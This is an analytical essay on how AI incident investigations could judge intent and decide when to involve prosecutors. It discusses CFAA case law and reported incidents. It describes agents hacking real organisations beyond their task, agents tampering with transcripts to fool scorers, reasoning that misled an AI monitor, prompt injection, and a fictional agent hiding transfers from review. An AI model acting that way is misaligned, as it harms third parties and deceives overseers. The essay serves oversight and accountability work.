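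In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) advise companies to document every decision about guardrails before making it, including the risks and who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The record can also prove that a named employee knew about the danger. If investigators treat these records mainly as evidence of guilt, companies will stop writing them. A trigger should therefore count a missing risk assessment at least as heavily as one that turned out to be wrong.

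### What a company knows

In the United States, a company is usually guilty of a crime if an employee commits it while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The bribed colleague was working for the rival, so his crime would not normally count as his employer's. The engineer was trying to serve a customer, so if her haste amounted to a crime, it might count as the company's.

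Cases are harder when no employee knew enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but reported none of these. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted only the bank, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction.

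The court reasoned that companies divide up their work, and with it their knowledge. If courts never combined what different employees know, a company could protect itself by keeping each employee ignorant of what the others do. This would be a real danger at an AI company where one team runs the tests, another watches the network and a third decides on releases.

Other courts have objected that adding up innocent pieces of knowledge can produce a guilty mind that nobody had. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit overturned a fraud verdict against a government contractor, SAIC, because the jury had been allowed to combine what different employees knew. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, an English court similarly held that prosecutors could not build a manslaughter case against the ferry company by adding together several people's failings. The bank case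 itself may be narrower than it looks, because the jurors could also consider whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

Combining employees' knowledge also works better for showing that a company knew a fact than for showing that it knew of a risk. According to OpenAI, its responders knew about the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not. A court that followed the bank case could find that OpenAI "knew" about the board when it restarted the tests. But recklessness requires awareness of a danger, and combining the facts that different employees knew doesn't establish that awareness if nobody inferred the danger from them.

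AI companies also store far more than their staff read. The transcripts of Anthropic's breaches were in its files for months before anyone noticed what they showed. Treating stored data as knowledge would make companies that keep good logs look guiltier than companies that keep none.

A decision about training can be even harder to classify. In a September 2026 reassessment of its breaches, Anthropic described training two versions of its model Mythos 5. One version had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up instead of getting round the obstacle. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found that version easier to work with, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes leaving out the practice was a mistake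 that probably made the model behave worse. On this account the decision was negligent at most, because the test results were only weak evidence of a problem. If the difference had been large and several managers had seen it, a prosecutor could reasonably ask whether the decision was reckless.

### The user and the planted instruction

When a user asks an agent to break into a computer, the user's intent is the clearest, even if the agent's reasoning looks innocent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, partly by telling the agent it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. An investigator who read only the agent's reasoning could have mistaken the attack for that testing.

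Careless instructions are more common and harder to judge. Suppose the clinic's receptionist typed, "Get the duplicates to zero, whatever it takes." Alston & Bird suggest that the main question in such cases is whether the unauthorised activity was a sufficiently foreseeable result of the instruction. A receptionist could hardly foresee that an agent would treat backups as an obstacle. A security consultant who gave the same order to an agent known for its hacking skills would have a weaker excuse.

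The instruction may also have come from an outsider. Agents read emails, web pages and documents, and they sometimes obey text that someone has planted there. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In July 2025 a hacker inserted an instruction into Amazon's Q coding assistant to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the affected version and said no customer resources had been harmed. If the clinic's agent had found a similar instruction in a scanned referral letter, the log would show it following an instruction that neither the receptionist nor the AI company had written.

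Investigators can test this by rerunning the agent without the suspicious text. If the agent leaves the backup alone in nearly every rerun, the text probably caused the deletion. Investigators would then need to know who created the letter and when it arrived, because a guilty user could plant the text himself as an excuse. The system therefore has to record each piece of text and where it came from.

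### What it would mean for a model to intend something

Some researchers define intention in a way that doesn't require a model to have conscious wishes. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one such definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). It uses a causal model of the situation, the agent's beliefs about it and a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for the agent. Roughly, the agent acts in order to affect something if a different action could have been expected to be at least as good for it, had that thing been guaranteed to turn out the same way.

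Suppose the clinic's agent gains 10 points for keeping duplicates at zero and loses 1 point for the effort of deleting the backup. The nightly restore would bring the duplicates back.

| Situation | Score if it deletes the backup | Score if it leaves the backup |
|---|---|---|
| As things were | 9 | 0 |
| The restore was going to fail anyway | 9 | 10 |
| The patients' treatment histories were going to be lost anyway, but the duplicates would still return | 9 | 0 |

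If the restore would have failed anyway, the agent would have done better to leave the backup alone, so it deleted the backup to stop the restore. Deleting the backup would still have been the better choice if the treatment histories were certain to be lost anyway, so their loss was a side effect. A lawyer would say that the agent acted with the purpose of preventing the restore and, if it foresaw the harm to patients, with knowledge of that harm.

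Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors developed this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Their definition also depends on whether another choice would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed, and they used it to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models from their behaviour. An investigator could rerun the clinic's agent a hundred times with a note saying that tonight's restore has been cancelled. If it stopped deleting the backup, she would have evidence of its aim without asking it.

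The difficulty is that nobody wrote down a utility function for a language model, and the model may not have a stable one. A note about the restore could also change the agent's behaviour for an unrelated reason, such as by reminding it that backups matter.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intent could leave nobody liable for the harm these programs cause. They would instead hold the people and companies that design and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care. On their view, a court can decide whether the clinic's supplier took enough precautions without deciding what the agent intended.

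The two approaches conflict less than they appear to. A court can ignore a model's aims when it decides who is liable, because fining or jailing a model would achieve nothing. A safety inquiry has to consider those aims because they affect which repair will work. An agent that misread a folder name needs clearer instructions, while one that deletes whatever blocks its goal may find another way to reach it after the company protects the backups. The formal definitions are therefore useful to the inquiry, even if prosecutors never cite them.

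### Three models and three real targets

Anthropic's own incidents show how hard it is to establish what a model believed. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had the task of finding a secret hidden on a fictional company's computer. The instructions said it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

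The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and took user data | The company was real but must be part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used a security firm's leaked credentials | The internet was simulated |
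| An unreleased research model | Broke into one company's application | The target was simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5 came close to the right answer early on, when it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because its systems showed the year as 2026. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

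In July, Anthropic said the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By 10 September it had changed its mind. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and it now described the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless.

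The change came largely from experiments in which researchers altered a transcript and let the model continue from there. When they strengthened the signs of a real internet at the point where Mythos 5 chose its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

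A lawyer would probably call this behaviour reckless in a person. The model continued when the signs grew strong, though a careful person would have stopped. It did stop after the explicit statement, which someone who wanted to hurt real companies would not have done. Wilful blindness fits less well because it requires deliberate avoidance, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading itself.

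Opus 4.7 misjudged whether it had permission. Adding a web domain registration record showing that the business was several years old barely changed its behaviour, and it still acted against the target in about 67 per cent of reruns. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes three quarters of the time. When they asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had, but it almost never asked itself that question.

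### What reasoning, repetition and reruns can show

A model's written reasoning is the most obvious place to look for its intent, but it can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Those models are old now, but when Anthropic reassessed its breaches in September, it again warned that written reasoning can be incomplete.

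Complete reasoning can also mislead. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1 per cent as real. Its explanations also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors, which flagged about 1 per cent of its actions when the reasoning was included and about half when it was removed. An investigator should therefore form a view of the model's actions before reading its explanation.

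An admission is probably better evidence than a denial. METR found that some of the agents in the July hack wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. That is hard to read as a mistake about the rules. A model that writes "this is only a simulation" may be reporting an honest error, repeating an assumption from its instructions or justifying what it was about to do regardless. Anthropic's interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal activity, gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had more doubts than it expressed. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic didn't treat the results as decisive.

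Repeated violations are weaker evidence of intent in a model than in a person. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. If an employee did the same thing nine times, few people would believe it was an accident. But each run starts without memory of the others, so one bad instruction can produce nine similar failures. The repetition shows that the model tends to exceed its scope under those conditions, which is important for safety, but it doesn't show that the model made nine separate decisions to break a known rule.

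Reruns can show that a model's good behaviour was not typical. In July, Anthropic reported that its research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. Researchers later restarted the model from that moment many times, allowing up to ten more actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about two times in three, but if the chances were strongly linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

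Another experiment came close to the formal test of intention. When researchers told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its original target had disappeared. This suggests that the later break-in was a way to finish an assignment it couldn't drop. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic's July search missed, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit because it had accidentally cut off its own target, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and also broke into a stranger's computer.

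Simulations can measure only roughly how common the behaviour is. Anthropic built a fake internet and ran each model 150 times on tasks whose only solution was off limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake in its reasoning, this time correctly. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the percentages, and neither shows what Mythos 5 believed when it published the package.

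### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Most of the legal argument about these incidents concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American law against hacking. A violation generally requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers.

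*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the best-known case about an experiment that escaped. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to show how weak computer security was. He wanted it to spread quietly, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy. He expected administrators to fake a yes, so he made the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and computers crashed at universities and military sites. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage.

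Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could face liability if it disables a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks. They rely on *Morris* and on a clause Congress added later, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage.

This argument's weakness is that recklessness in the clause applies only to the damage, while the access must still be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which Porsche's remote software update allegedly damaged its customers' cars, but Porsche had meant to send the update. To convict somebody at OpenAI, a prosecutor would probably need to show that they wanted the agents to break in, knew they would, or were wilfully blind to it. Alston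 & Bird point out that ignored warnings could help show wilful blindness. But seeing agents use a message board falls far short of believing they will very probably hack another company.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled on a different question, who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts after Amazon had told the company to stop. A district court had barred the browser from Amazon's site. Stockopedia reported that one judge asked at the appeal hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), it held that the customer who gives the agent a task, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

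The ruling gives AI developers some protection when a customer misuses an agent, but Ropes & Gray (2026) note that it was limited to the facts presented. It was also preliminary, and the case has gone back to the lower court. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that the ruling concerned agents acting for human users, not autonomous ones. If courts extended the reasoning to the July hack, it might not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI had set the agents' task itself. It would then be in the customer's position, and the access might count as its own. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

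The clinic case would depend on another part of the Act, because the agent had valid permission to reach the backup. That part makes it a crime to knowingly send a command and, by doing so, intentionally cause unauthorised damage. This covers the colleague who took the rival's money, but not the receptionist or the engineer, who never wanted to damage anything.

British law has much the same gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a harmful system should be a crime. Another offence in the Act covers reckless damage, but only if the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorised. In both countries, the case that any particular person committed a crime in the July hack looks weaker than the hack's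 scale suggests. Civil claims for negligence and other rules that don't depend on intent avoid this problem.

### What a trigger can use early

Investigators can make some findings about intent within days, while others take months:

| Finding | When it is usually available | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wiped logs or used a colleague's account | Hours or days | Count towards a handover to a prosecutor |
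| The user asked for the harm, or an outsider planted the instruction | Days, if the full text survives | Support a handover aimed at that person |
| Somebody received a specific warning and carried on | Days or weeks | Support a handover only if the trigger covers recklessness |
| The agent wrote that its target was real or off limits | Days | Stop the agent and warn others |
| What the company knew as a whole, and whether it was wilfully blind | Months | Wait for the adversarial investigation |
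| Whether an accepted risk was justified | Months | Wait for a regulator or court |
| What the model believed or was trying to do | Weeks of reruns, and perhaps never | Guide repairs and retraining |

The early findings mostly concern what people did and what they had been told. A trigger needs only enough evidence to justify the next step, so these findings can be sufficient without proving intent. An agent's admission that it was breaking the rules should be treated as an urgent safety finding. It is also evidence against staff who read it and let the agent continue, but it doesn't show that any person wanted the harm.

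A trigger shouldn't depend on the model's state of mind. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, published them a week later and withdrew its account of what Mythos 5 believed within another six weeks. A rule that depended on that belief would have led to one decision in July and possibly a different one in September. Until then, the decision would have relied on the model's own explanation.

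## Triggers based on conduct instead of intent

A trigger that has to work within days needs to be based on observable conduct, because finding out what a person intended can take months, and investigators may never learn what an agent was trying to do.

Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) already base their triggers partly on conduct. Under the rules of the VA National Center for Patient Safety, which sets the hospitals' safety methods, an event moves from the ordinary safety analysis to an administrative investigation or a similar channel if it results from a criminal act, a purposefully unsafe act, a provider's abuse of alcohol or drugs, or abuse of a patient. The centre calls all of these "intentional unsafe acts", but a nurse who smells alcohol on a surgeon's breath can report it without knowing what he intended. In an older set of questions for safety teams,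 the centre put such acts first, ahead of staff training.

After an AI incident, six kinds of conduct could serve as triggers:

| Conduct | Who or what could cause it | Innocent explanation | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records altered or withheld after notice | Staff, the company, an automatic deletion job or the agent | Emergency repairs, or routine deletion that nobody switched off | Keeping few records in the first place |
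| A false statement to investigators | Anyone they interview | A poor memory, or trust in a false log | Answering "I don't recall" to everything |
| A recorded warning left unanswered | The manager who received it, or whoever failed to pass it on | Too many alerts, or a reply by phone | Discouraging written warnings, or sending stock replies |
| Refusal of agreed access | The company or its partners | Security, privacy or legal privilege | Agreeing to very little at the start |
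| Severe harm still unexplained at a deadline | Possibly nobody | The cause is hard to find | Filing a convenient explanation on time |
| Model behaviour that hides actions from overseers | The model, its training, a user or a member of staff | A reset or a faulty tool left a gap in the log | Telling an agent to mislead, then blaming it |

### Records and statements

Deleting a log is suspicious mainly if the person knew that investigators wanted it, so a trigger based on deletion needs a clear point at which the person was told. OpenAI received notice on 3 August 2026 in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), signed by the attorneys general of 15 states. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material about the July hack and related matters, including anything from an internal review, and warned that a court could penalise the company for failing to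 do so.

Some of the evidence had changed before then for good reasons. In its first response to the hack, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled machines that agents had taken over and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. A trigger that counted every such change would penalise companies for stopping an attack.

Records can also disappear before anyone expects an investigation. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB wanted to know who had worked on the panel at Boeing's factory the previous September. Boeing could find no record of the work. It had also recorded over the security video, probably more than two months before the accident, because it normally kept footage for 30 days. The missing paperwork was a serious safety problem, but neither gap showed that anyone was hiding something from investigators.

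A fair rule would make the company explain each gap in its records before anyone draws conclusions. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to produce documents from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, required OpenAI to identify who had destroyed any missing document, and when, how and why. An AI protocol could allow, say, three days for those answers. A deletion would count towards a handover only if the company gave no answer or independent records contradicted its answer.

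U.S. federal courts make a similar distinction in civil cases. Since 2015, judges have been able to impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic records only if a party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Without that intent, judges can only make up for the damage to the opponent's case.

False statements need similar care. If the clinic's engineer gives the wrong day for the permission change, the investigator should show her the log entry and let her correct herself without holding the first answer against her. If she sticks to it after seeing several independent records, she may be lying, though some people are simply sure of a wrong memory. To count as a trigger, the statement should also concern something important, such as who switched off a monitor.

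Investigators can abuse this trigger too, by asking a question only because they expect a lie. Requiring them to show the witness the record before her answer can count toward the trigger removes most of the temptation. The trigger won't catch someone who falsely claims to remember nothing, because investigators can rarely prove what a person remembers.

An AI agent's false explanation is model output and shouldn't count as a false statement to investigators. An employee who repeats it may believe it is true.

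Even ordinary records can be wrong about who did something. The VA's inspector general (VA OIG, 2026) found that a patient's assessment note appeared to come from a psychologist who had neither done the assessment nor had contact with the patient that day. The inspectors learned from interviews that a technician had done it, and they described a practice called reauthoring, which makes notes appear under the wrong person's name. An investigator who trusted the note could easily have thought the psychologist was lying.

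### Warnings, access and deadlines

The state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks" before July. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had ended up disconnected in some earlier tests. They also cited people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once. The attorneys general treated this difficulty as another warning sign, but it is also a plausible innocent explanation for why employees might have missed a warning sign.

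A warning should count towards the trigger only if it was specific, reached somebody who could act on it, and led to no recorded decision within a set time. "An agent reached the internet during Tuesday's test" is specific enough, but "agents may be dangerous" is too vague. A reasoned decision to carry on should be accepted as an answer even if it turns out to be wrong, because otherwise the trigger would punish bad judgement. To guard against stock replies, investigators can check whether anyone opened the evidence before replying.

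This trigger also makes the people who gave the warnings important witnesses. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office told the company to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. Those names would help investigators find the right people quickly. But an engineer who knows the state will get her name may hesitate to write the next warning. The outside custodian could hold the list and ask each person whether they are willing to talk.

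Refused access is easier to prove, provided the parties agreed in writing what investigators could see. A company with something to hide can therefore avoid this trigger by promising very little access. METR could not have accused OpenAI of breaching their agreement by withholding information about its safeguards, because they had agreed from the start to exclude that subject. A legal minimum for access would close this gap.

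Regulators usually respond to a refusal with a compulsory demand, which is not an accusation. They also issue such demands when nobody has refused anything. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and had served it with a subpoena by 2 October. He wanted more detail about the security and risks of its models.

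Severe harm that remains unexplained is the weakest sign of wrongdoing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which thought several changes that had looked beneficial on their own might have combined badly. If an update like that had seriously hurt people and the company had missed a 30-day deadline to explain why, detectives would still have had no particular crime to investigate. Outside investigators should take over the inquiry from a company that misses the deadline, but the missed deadline shouldn't count against any individual.

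A deadline also encourages companies to produce a convenient answer. VA OIG judged that the root cause analysis leaders completed in the psychologist's case was not credible. Outside reviewers should therefore test a company's explanation, for example by checking whether the failure stops when they remove the supposed cause.

### When a model hides what it did

At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts METR examined after the July hack showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but their aim matters little for this trigger because the altered record can also mislead an investigator. METR also found that the agents' main technique left visible traces because they had to set it up in the transcript. Investigators can therefore look for these preparations as well as false entries.

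Gaps in a log often have mundane causes, such as system resets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also describes how an agent may fail to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages. The same fault could make an agent report a success that never happened.

People can exploit this trigger as well. An employee could tell an agent to leave something out of its log and then blame the agent, so investigators need the agent's full instructions. A developer could also train a model until it stopped showing signs of hiding things, without changing the underlying behaviour.

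### Badges of fraud

Courts have inferred intent from outward signs for centuries. In *Twyne's Case*, decided by an English court in 1601, a man named Pierce owed money to two people and secretly gave everything he owned to one of them. He kept the goods, including sheep that he went on shearing and marking as his own. The judges treated the secrecy, the pending lawsuit and Pierce's continued use of the goods as signs of fraud, along with the deed's statement that the gift was honest.

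Lawyers call such signs "badges of fraud". The list that the IRS gives its examiners still includes secrecy, the transfer of nearly all of a debtor's property, and continued use of what the debtor has supposedly given away. Other signs on the list resemble the triggers for AI:

| What tax examiners look for | Closest conduct in an AI incident | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying records just after an examination starts | Deleting logs after notice | The agent or an automatic job may have done it |
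| Books that don't match the tax return | An agent's log that doesn't match independent records | The company may not know that they differ |
| Ignoring an accountant's advice | Ignoring a safety warning | The accountant usually knows the tax rules, while nobody may know how likely the danger is |
| Refusing to provide records | Refusing agreed access | Releasing the material may expose other people's data or a working attack |

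Taxpayers usually control their own books, so false books tend to implicate the taxpayer or someone close to them. But an AI agent can write its own log, and a false log may mislead the company itself.

The IRS's restraint is probably a better model than its list. Its *Field Collection Fraud Development* (2024) requires an officer to call a suspected fraud "potential" in her notes and bars her from writing that her findings prove a crime. Claiming a firm indication of fraud requires explaining exactly how the taxpayer deceived the government. If the case goes to the criminal division, the referral must also include the taxpayer's own explanation.

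An AI protocol could adopt all of these rules. Under them, a log that merely looked suspicious would not justify a handover, but a handover might be justified if an engineer deleted the access log from her own account two hours after notice and then said it had never existed.

IRS examiners also learn that most fraud cases involve taxpayers with poor internal controls or little separation of duties. That doesn't mean most businesses with poor controls are fraudulent. Many AI start-ups probably have poor controls and honest staff, so poor controls would make a bad trigger.

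### A split switch

An inquiry could handle suspicion of the model separately from suspicion of people. Investigators would treat the model's records and explanations as possibly false from the start, even without evidence of wrongdoing. They would treat staff, users or the company as adversaries only after a separate trigger, and people would then get notices and lawyers.

Suspecting a model requires no legal safeguards, because a model has no right to silence and can't lose a job. A mistaken suspicion wastes some computing time and perhaps causes a day's delay, so under the threshold formula, even a small chance that the log is false justifies checking it.

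OpenAI now has a similar rule for monitoring its agents. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the agents' work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Presuming guilt in this way would be unfair to an engineer, but it is sensible for software that can break into another company's systems over a weekend.

Investigators would check the model's log, rerun the model and restrict what it can do. The restrictions should cover only the suspected fault, because customers may depend on the model. If it has moved money without permission, investigators can block its access to payments and still let it answer questions.

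Suspicion of the model can turn into suspicion of a person, though. In the clinic case, checking whether the agent forged the entry about the engineer's account threatens nobody, but if the entry is genuine, it becomes evidence against her. The safety investigator should tell her the result before interviewing her again, because a test of the model could otherwise become a secret investigation of her. The exception is when she might destroy evidence that nobody has copied yet.

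The split might also make people more candid. An engineer may find it easier to explain how an agent could have falsified its log if she knows the agent is the suspect. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a frightened employee may not notice the difference.

### One incident in three versions

The incident below is fictional. It illustrates how the rules described above could fit together, and no authority uses this exact procedure.

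A savings company rents an agent to check its customers' balances. One night the agent moves $240,000 into a single account, taking $3,000 from each of 80 accounts. It writes in its log that it has checked the balances and made no transfers. The bank's records show all 80 transfers, and the bank reverses them the next morning. Since nobody has lost money, a public safety inquiry starts without a parallel adversarial investigation.

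The first hours are the same whatever the cause. Responders cut off the agent's access to payments, and the custodian copies its transcript, permissions and instructions, along with staff messages and the bank's records. Because the log contradicts the bank's records, nobody relies on it. The AI company that supplied the agent also stops it from making payments for other customers. From then on, the three versions differ:

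| Step | An employee disabled a monitor | A user planted instructions | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The custodian adds the monitor's access records | The custodian adds everything the agent read that night | The custodian adds the agent's training and test records |
| Review | A night operator's account switched off the monitor 20 minutes before the transfers; he denies it, even after seeing the record | Text in a payment reference told the agent to move the money and hide it; the agent obeys in 46 of 50 reruns, and in none without the text | The agent moves money in 31 of 50 reruns of its normal task, and leaves the transfers out of its log in 28 of them |
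| Decision | A prosecutor takes the case | A prosecutor takes the case against the user only | The safety inquiry keeps the case |
| Notice to witnesses | The operator gets a written notice and time to find a lawyer, and his colleagues learn that detectives are involved | Staff learn that detectives are investigating the user and that their own statements keep their protection | Staff learn that it is still a safety inquiry |
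| Handover | Detectives get the access records and the denial | Detectives get the text, the bank's records and the results of the reruns | None |
| Possible return | The prosecutor drops the theft case after three weeks, and the safety inquiry regains the lead | The safety inquiry continues throughout, whatever happens to the user | None needed, but an old warning later puts the company under review |

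In the employee version, the operator's denial matters more than the disabled monitor, because staff also switch monitors off for maintenance and the agent might have used his account. Before anyone accuses him, the custodian's technicians rule out that the agent did so, using sign-in records that were held by a separate company and that the agent couldn't access. His denial can go to the prosecutor because the notice before his interview said that deliberate lies were not protected. The filter team withholds the rest of the interview.

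The detectives then find no payment to the operator and no link to the account that received the money. The monitor had woken the operator 11 times that week with false alarms, so he switched it off to get some sleep, then lied because he was afraid of losing his job. The handover was reasonable given the evidence, but it delayed the inquiry by three weeks. The other night staff said very little during that time, though any of them could have explained the false alarms on the first day.

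The case can return to the safety investigator the way a tax case returns to an IRS examiner. If the criminal division declines a referral, the examiner resumes her work and can refer the case again if new firm indications of fraud appear. In the AI case, every witness should also get a letter saying that the detectives have finished and what could lead them to reopen their investigation. Anything the operator told the detectives remains unprotected, and he may well refuse to speak to the safety investigator again. The prosecutor still has to decide whether to charge him for the lie. Since the lie caused little harm, a charge would probably do more to frighten future witnesses than to deter liars.

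In the user version, the planted text came with a one-dollar payment from a named customer. That makes the case seem simpler, but a thief may have used the customer's login. The detectives can investigate this without staff statements, since all the evidence they receive comes from records and reruns. Meanwhile, the safety inquiry has to find out quickly why the agent obeys text in a payment reference, because anyone with a dollar could copy the attack.

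An AI safety inquiry needs to decide the cause independently of detectives, who might prefer a safety report that blames only the user. The U.S. Code gives the NTSB this independence by letting other federal agencies take part in its investigations but not in its decision about the probable cause.

If neither an employee nor a user caused the transfers, the reruns become the main evidence. The agent had instructions to make the balances match a total and a warning that a person would review every transfer. When technicians remove the warning, the agent still moves money about as often but leaves the transfers out of its log in only two of 50 reruns. It seems to hide them to avoid the review. The AI company therefore has to retrain the agent or keep it away from payments, whether or not this counts as intent.

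A month later, an engineer tells the safety inquiry that another customer complained in March about transfers missing from a log. The complaint reached a product manager, who never replied. The engineer's remark stays behind the firewall, but the complaint is part of the factual record. A regulator can find it in a routine search of the custodian's copies for earlier complaints, and then ask the company why nobody answered it.

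### The Hugging Face warnings

Going by their dates, OpenAI's warnings would have justified suspicion of its agents weeks before the July hack. The alarm on 27 June was genuine, so responders would have had to pause the test that day if OpenAI's new 30-minute rule had existed and covered that kind of alert.

The case for treating people as suspects is much weaker. Someone answered the warning on 27 June, although their advice to let the test continue was wrong. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the storage of the service that agents had broken into and made repairs before restarting its tests. The closest thing to an unanswered warning is the sighting in late May of an agent breaking its test's internet rules, because OpenAI's account of it mentions no decision that followed. This would justify asking the company how it handles warnings, but it doesn't point to an individual whom a prosecutor should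 investigate.

The other triggers would probably not have applied to OpenAI or its staff. OpenAI explained the hack in August, and there is no public evidence that it refused agreed access, or that anyone deleted records after the 3 August notice or lied to investigators. Under conduct-based triggers, OpenAI would have had to restrict the agents in June and, in August, answer questions about its warnings, but no employee would have become a suspect.

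The state attorneys general were harsher and accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". They sent their letter between METR's first two visits, so staff who spoke to METR later in August had reason to think state lawyers might read the notes.

### Too many switches

Having six triggers makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each one wrongly fires in 5 per cent of innocent incidents, independently of the others. At least one would fire in about 26 per cent of innocent incidents, but two or more would fire in only about 3 per cent. The inquiry should therefore usually respond to a single trigger by preserving evidence and asking questions. A handover should require two triggers that don't share an obvious innocent cause, or one that nobody can believably explain.

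Such a protocol is also hard to explain to a nervous witness. But she doesn't need to know all six triggers, only whether detectives are involved and what happens to her statements, and the two written notices cover both. The triggers also matter less after a serious incident, when separate safety and adversarial inquiries should run from the first day. In that case, they mainly determine when detectives may treat a particular person as a suspect.

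### Silence on legal advice

The IRS lists failure to answer questions as an example of obstructing an examination. An AI protocol shouldn't copy this. Since 1965, American prosecutors have not been allowed to tell a jury that a defendant's refusal to testify is evidence of guilt, although civil courts can sometimes draw conclusions from silence.

Careful lawyers often tell innocent clients to say nothing. If silence led to a handover, the clinic's engineer would have to choose between following her lawyer's advice and keeping detectives away. She would reasonably see the offer of a blame-free interview as a trap.

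Silence is different when the company arranges it. If the company agreed to make its staff available and then pressed them all to refuse interviews, it has broken its access agreement. Investigators can ask the engineer's own lawyer, whom the company didn't choose, whether refusing was her own decision.

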